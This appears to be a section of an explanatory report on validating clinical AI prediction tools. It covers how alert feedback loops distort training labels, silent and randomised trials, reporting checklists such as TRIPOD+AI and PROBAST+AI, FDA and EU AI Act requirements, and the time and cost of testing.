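The tool uses requests for an intensive-care review as an input. Before the launch, doctors made these requests out of their own concern for a patient. Since the launch, some doctors have requested a review because of an alert, and the request raises the patient's score again the next morning, just as a move to an observation ward could. A new version trained on these records would learn from the old version's alerts.

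Alerts also change the label. Suppose that 10 of every 100 flagged patients would move to intensive care if nobody saw the alerts. When doctors see the alerts, early treatment prevents 4 of these transfers, but cautious doctors transfer 5 other patients because of the alert. The hospital now records 11 transfers per 100 flags. The tool looks as accurate as before, and nobody could tell from this figure alone that the alerts had prevented some transfers and caused other, unnecessary ones.

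Running the tool silently again would give a cleaner measurement, but it becomes difficult once staff depend on its alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed them for patient care, so staff saw the new version's alerts while the old version ran in the background.

One solution is to hide the alerts for a small random group of patients, whose records then show what happens without alerts. This is acceptable while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but hard to defend after a trial has shown that they save lives. The hospital can then have clinicians review a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. It should also track how often each input is missing, how many alerts staff receive, and how well the tool does for patients without a review request. A new laboratory system or order form is a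 reason to repeat the silent test.

User feedback is easier to collect, but it measures whether people find a system useful. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) analyses four and a half months of clinicians' use of a language model inside a health record, using their acceptance of each answer as the measure of success. A doctor may readily accept an answer that repeats the doctor's own suspicion, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the system contributes anything new.

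### Reporting guidelines

Journals and reviewers use several checklists for medical prediction studies, and parts of them concern leakage and cues. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report. These include how and when they measured each input, which treatments patients received, whether the people who judged the outcome were blinded, how the training and test data differed, and any variation between hospitals.

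The TRIPOD+AI checklist has no item on leakage, and a result can become available later than the time of measurement, as with the 6 a.m. blood test. A study could also use discharge codes, report this openly and still follow the checklist. Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting and is not a tool for judging quality.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 18 questions for judging the risk of bias when researchers evaluate a model. Its glossary defines data leakage as the accidental use of development data in the evaluation. A diagnosis code entered after discharge does not fit this definition, but the tool covers such codes in its section on predictors. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* summarises that section as including predictors' "availability at the time of intended use". A reviewer who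 checks only for leakage as the glossary defines it could miss these codes.

These tools also depend on what researchers disclose. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many of the studies it reviewed did not report safeguards against leakage, so the new version would mostly have measured poor reporting.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it emphasises where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, and whether there was an external test. A reader with this information could notice, for instance, that the healthy and diseased patients came from different hospitals.

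### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI that counts as a medical device. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routes for software in that field. Most products enter through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or through De Novo review for new types of device. The maker can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to the model and how they will be tested. For a model that retrains on hospital records, those tests need to account for the effect of its own alerts.

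The FDA's nonbinding principles for good machine-learning practice, first published in 2021 with the Canadian and British regulators, come closer to addressing shortcut cues. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data in patients, site and method of collection, and possible confounders should be considered when planning tests.

Regulators can authorise a medical AI device that no one has shown to benefit patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5 percent had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

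The European Union's AI Act classes tools that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that suits the intended purpose and takes account of the particular setting of use. They must also examine the data for bias and monitor the system after it goes on sale. If the system continues to learn after sale, they must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act does not require a specific test for leakage or shortcut cues.

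In July 2026, an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as courts, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, buyers who want this evidence will often have to ask for it in their contracts.

### Time and cost

The main objection to this procedure is that it is slow and expensive and leaves patients without a useful tool in the meantime. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined groups that had introduced software to predict patients' deterioration in adult hospitals. Their silent evaluations averaged 4.4 months and their small clinical trials 10.1 months. Trials that measure deaths can also be very large. A trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1.0 to 0.8 percent. It needs more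 if it randomises whole wards.

Much of the work in a silent trial is checking the answers. At about 2 cents per note, Gallifant and colleagues' system could process all 884 notes for less than 20 dollars. In their later experiment, people working without help took a median of 428 seconds per note. At that rate, one person would need about 105 hours to read all 884.

But a hospital doesn't have to fund every step at once. Listing the inputs and scoring the unrecognised cases requires no new patients and would rule out many weak tools. *The silent trial* found, without the expense of a clinical trial, that a model did no better than chance. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure an early result closely linked to the outcome of interest, which can show whether a larger trial is worth its cost.

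Randomised trials can also fit into ordinary care. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend drawing on pragmatic trials, which take place under everyday conditions, and adaptive trials, which change as results come in. A hospital that plans to introduce a tool one ward at a time can randomise the order at little extra cost.

Skipping the tests can also waste staff time. The invented tool raises 1,000 false alarms in 100 days. If staff spend 10 minutes on each, they lose about 167 hours every 100 days, which is more than the estimated time for checking Gallifant and colleagues' notes. Delaying a tool to test it does more harm if the tool would save lives, but nobody can know whether it would before testing it. In the review of deterioration software, every group that reported fewer deaths had run a small clinical trial first,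 compared with half of all groups. The trials may not have caused the better results, since groups that run trials are also better placed to detect a fall in deaths.
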